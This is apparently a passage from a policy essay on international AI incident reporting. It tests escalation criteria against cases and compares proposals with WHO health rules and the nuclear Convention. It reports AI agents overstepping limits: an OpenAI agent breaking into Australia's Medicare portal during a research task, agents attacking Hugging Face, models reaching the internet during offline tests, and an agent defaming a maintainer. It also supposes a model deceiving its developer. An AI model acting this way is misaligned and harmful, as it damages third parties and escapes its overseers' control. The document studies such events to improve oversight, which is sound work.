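| xAI's Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including children | Escalate |
| Researchers found an exposed database with access to AI agents' accounts on the Moltbook platform | Alert |
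| ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence | Escalate |
| An AI agent publicly defamed a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role is unknown | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets with little human review | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert authorities to violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard |
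| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign in several countries | Escalate |
| Pro-Kremlin groups planted disinformation online for AI models to absorb in training | Escalate |

The criteria worked best for single, serious events with a traceable cause, and less well for harm that builds up from many small events. Grok produced about 6,700 images an hour at its peak, and each one alone would have scored only 2 or 3 for severity. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* gives two conflicting explanations for the decision to escalate. In one passage, the images reached the severity threshold when taken together; in another, they did not, and only their spread across borders led to escalation. If the second explanation is right, the severity scale failed in a case that regulators in twelve jurisdictions were investigating.

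The team was also inconsistent when it discarded a case for being military, because the second criterion excludes no field. Gomez and colleagues suggest that officials could refer such cases to defence channels instead of dropping them.

OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed signs of serious mental health problems. A problem that is present every week would keep an alarm on permanently. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose escalating only when the rate rises abnormally, but someone would first have to decide what rate is normal.

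Surprisingly, the Canadian case did not lead to an alert, even though an American company would have had to warn Canadian police. But arguably it needed only a telephone call to the police, not an international response.

The ten cases are useful mainly for finding gaps in the criteria, many of which Gomez and colleagues report themselves. They cannot show how often tired officials with incomplete facts would get the answer wrong, because the framework's designers chose and judged the cases.

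### What current reporting duties miss

The same exercise exposed weaknesses in the EU and Californian reporting duties. Both generally require a report only after harm is confirmed, but a developer that detects the theft of its model may never learn what the thieves did with it. Both also define an incident as a single event, so a company doesn't have to report the combined total of many events that each fall below the threshold.

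Some European triggers depend on legal judgments that an engineer on a night shift cannot make, such as whether an incident infringes EU laws on fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on measurable signs of such an infringement. The EU's voluntary code also has no separate channel for reporting near misses. The AI Office may learn of a near miss when a company updates its safety framework or its report on a model. A near miss may also appear in a report on a serious incident, possibly as late as 60 days after the company has resolved that incident.

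Intelligence agencies, journalists and media researchers found the Russian influence campaign. A reporting duty on developers would not have caught it, because nothing in their own systems revealed it. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado therefore recommend mapping who can see which data at each stage of an incident before deciding who must report it.

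### The Medicare breach as a test

WHO's own test is simpler. A country must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes. If governments had adapted this test to AI before an OpenAI agent hacked into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026, somebody could first have answered the questions on 12 August, because OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by then.

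1. *Is the impact on people's safety or on essential services serious?* Probably not. The agent retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. An official who considered potential harm might answer yes, because the portal still had the flaw and a criminal could have used it.
2. *Is the event unusual or unexpected?* Yes, because the agent had the ordinary task of researching medical spending and broke into a government system to do it. But this answer would change as such breaches became common. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unintended activity by its agents. If officials came to see this as routine, they would stop reporting it just as the problem grew.
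3. *Is there a significant risk of international spread?* This depends on the meaning of "spread". The agent had crossed a border at the start, and there is no public evidence that it moved from the portal to systems in other countries. However, the same kind of agent could behave in the same way elsewhere. If recurrence counts as spread, the answer is yes.
4. *Is there a significant risk of international restrictions?* For AI, this would mean other governments restricting the model or the company. Nobody could have known in August. Australia later responded with hearings and began to consider a reporting law.

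The breach therefore gets two yeses only if "spread" is read broadly. A government that wanted to stay silent could defend counting just one.

It is also unclear which government should have reported the event. The health rules place that duty on the state where the event occurs, which would be Australia, but Australia did not know about it. If the duty had fallen on the United States and OpenAI had been required to report at once, the health deadlines of 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification would have ended on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian agency and a month before the agency took the portal offline.

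Australia might have missed the same deadlines. Staff found OpenAI's email on 11 September, so a 72-hour deadline would have passed on 14 September, when they were only starting to check whether the flaw was real. The country's AI Safety Institute, a natural choice for a national contact point, heard about the breach on 19 September.

In the flow chart of Gomez and colleagues, the outcome depends on how an official groups the evidence. Considered alone, the breach would probably lead to a near-miss alert or to nothing, because it harmed one country and had stopped. But about three weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company. If the two events share a technical cause, they form a group with confirmed harm in two countries, which leads to escalation. In August only OpenAI knew about both events, so nobody else could have connected them.

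### Detection without the government's help

WHO can learn of an outbreak from a local newspaper, and radiation monitors in one country can detect a release in another, but the evidence of an AI incident may exist only in a company's logs. When Anthropic contacted organisations that its models had broken into, the two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Public databases are a weak substitute for this outside detection. Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half the entries in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. They also found that its main sources were American and European news outlets, so it could easily miss an incident covered only by the Indonesian press.

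Victims do sometimes notice, as Hugging Face and WorkOS did. Outside researchers can also test a publicly available model, whereas nobody can safely recreate an outbreak to check a rumour. The health rules would work well in these cases. An office could collect unofficial reports, ask the government concerned about them and warn others if it got no answer. The office would need a mandate and some staff, but no new technology.

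It would help much less if a model deceived its developer inside a laboratory. The only unofficial source might then be an employee, who would need better protection than the health rules give. WHO must normally pass on a source's identity, and an AI company could quickly identify the engineers who knew about the problem.

### Companies hold the facts

A health ministry can usually get case numbers from its hospitals, but a government questioned about an AI incident may have to ask a company that has no duty to reply. Gomez and colleagues found gaps in the data for nearly all their test cases, most often because developers held the records of what users and models had done. They doubt that companies would hand over such records unless legally required to.

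A similar problem arose with the nuclear Convention, because private companies run many reactors. The Convention makes each state responsible for reporting accidents at companies under its jurisdiction. This works because governments license reactors and can demand information from their operators. An AI agreement could easily include the same clause, but a government without a system like Ortega's would have little to report.

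A single government often controls nearly all the evidence of an outbreak, but the evidence of an AI incident may be spread among the developer's country, the victim's country and the country that hosts the servers. An agreement requiring each of them to report what it knows would make it harder for any one government to keep an incident secret.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A full account of how an agent escaped could help others repeat the escape, and companies want to protect their designs. But a useful warning often needs few details. In the spring of 2026, AI models from several companies got onto the internet during tests that were supposed to be offline. A one-line message telling developers to check their test environments would have revealed no trade secrets and given attackers little help.

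The nuclear Convention separates a basic notification from the technical details and protects the confidentiality of only the details. An AI agreement could do the same. The first message would include the model's name, a description of its behaviour and the signs to look for. Experts who needed the logs could receive them in confidence.

This would not solve every case. If a model has given useful help with a biological weapon, merely naming it shows criminals which model to try. If the model runs only on the company's servers, officials could delay publication until the company had blocked such requests. For an open-weight model, the danger has no clear end, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. Governments might then reasonably keep the details secret for years, but they should have to give a specific reason and review it.

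### Hours instead of weeks

The attack on Hugging Face lasted three days, and in the WorkOS case the theft was over before anyone noticed. A government that took the full 72 hours allowed under the health rules would often report such an attack after it had ended, and an emergency committee would take even longer.

But in 2026 the long delays came before anyone sent a warning. OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before the company told Australia. A 72-hour delay would have been short by comparison, and the warning would still have been useful while the flaw remained open.

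An AI alert system could also set several deadlines. Gomez and colleagues describe an EU cybersecurity directive that requires an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Technical teams could send each other a short early warning while senior officials took longer to decide whether to call the event an emergency. For an attack that is still under way, even 24 hours is too long, and the nuclear Convention's requirement to notify "forthwith" is a better model.

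### Agreeing on a threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes discussions between AI companies and experts from nuclear power and aviation. It warns against relying too much on the comparison with those industries, because they use precise, probabilistic thresholds, while AI experts have not agreed on what the different kinds of threshold mean.

That is a strong objection to copying nuclear power's engineering standards but a weaker one to copying its warning system, because governments accepted the vague wording of both the nuclear Convention and WHO's test without first agreeing on a measurement.

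The vagueness allowed Japan to report the Fukushima accident under the clause for voluntary notifications, and a government could treat a serious AI incident the same way. Gomez and colleagues let each country set its own threshold values, which would make their framework easier to accept. But two governments could then apply the same flow chart to the same incident and reach opposite conclusions.

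A short list of events that every country must report would be harder to avoid. The three immediate triggers are a good start, but they also need work. For example, OpenAI did not know between 11 and 20 July that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it could have shut them down at any time, so it is debatable whether it lacked a "confirmed ability" to do so.

### No organisation has the job

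WHO and the IAEA had members, staff and budgets long before governments gave them their current warning duties. AI has no equivalent organization, and researchers have given less attention to who should do this work than to what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds little guidance on how to divide tasks and responsibilities in AI incident reporting.

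The health system's default of binding every country would be especially hard to reproduce for AI. WHO's regulations bind every member that does not object in time. No AI body has this power, so a new agreement would bind only the countries that signed it. The United States, home to many of the leading developers, opposes giving international bodies authority over AI.

The nuclear example is more encouraging, because that Convention needed only three consenting states to take effect. A few countries could name round-the-clock contact points and pay an existing organisation to forward their messages. Without the United States they would miss much of what American companies know, but they could still warn each other about incidents on their own territory. Australia could then have warned others about the Medicare breach in September, though not in June.

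### What would a reporting country gain?

A country that reports an outbreak may lose trade, but it can also receive vaccines and medical teams. A developer's home country would get less in return for reporting an AI incident, and the report would expose the developer to lawsuits and foreign restrictions and might reveal a weakness to a rival. The benefits also seem uneven. Any country can have the next outbreak, but most advanced AI models come from the United States and China, so these two would send many of the warnings and other countries would receive them.

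However, American organisations were among the victims in 2026, and the United States would want to know if a Chinese model was attacking its hospitals. A country that gives prompt warnings has a better claim to receive them. A country would also have less reason to stay silent if the victim's government could publish on its own, as Australia did. This is the same incentive as in Ge's model for WHO, and it works only if the victim is likely to find out.

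Governments could make reporting less risky for companies by promising not to use a company's prompt report against it. Gomez and colleagues point to civil aviation, where international rules separate accident investigations from questions of blame. Such a promise would probably lead to franker reports, but one that was too broad would protect negligent companies. California is suing OpenAI over its loss of control of AI agents, and broad immunity could make such cases much harder to bring.

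Help with containment may be the most tangible reward for sending a warning. If an agent is running on servers in another country, the developer's government cannot order them offline, but that country's government may be able to. To get that help, the developer's government has to send the warning while the agent is still running.
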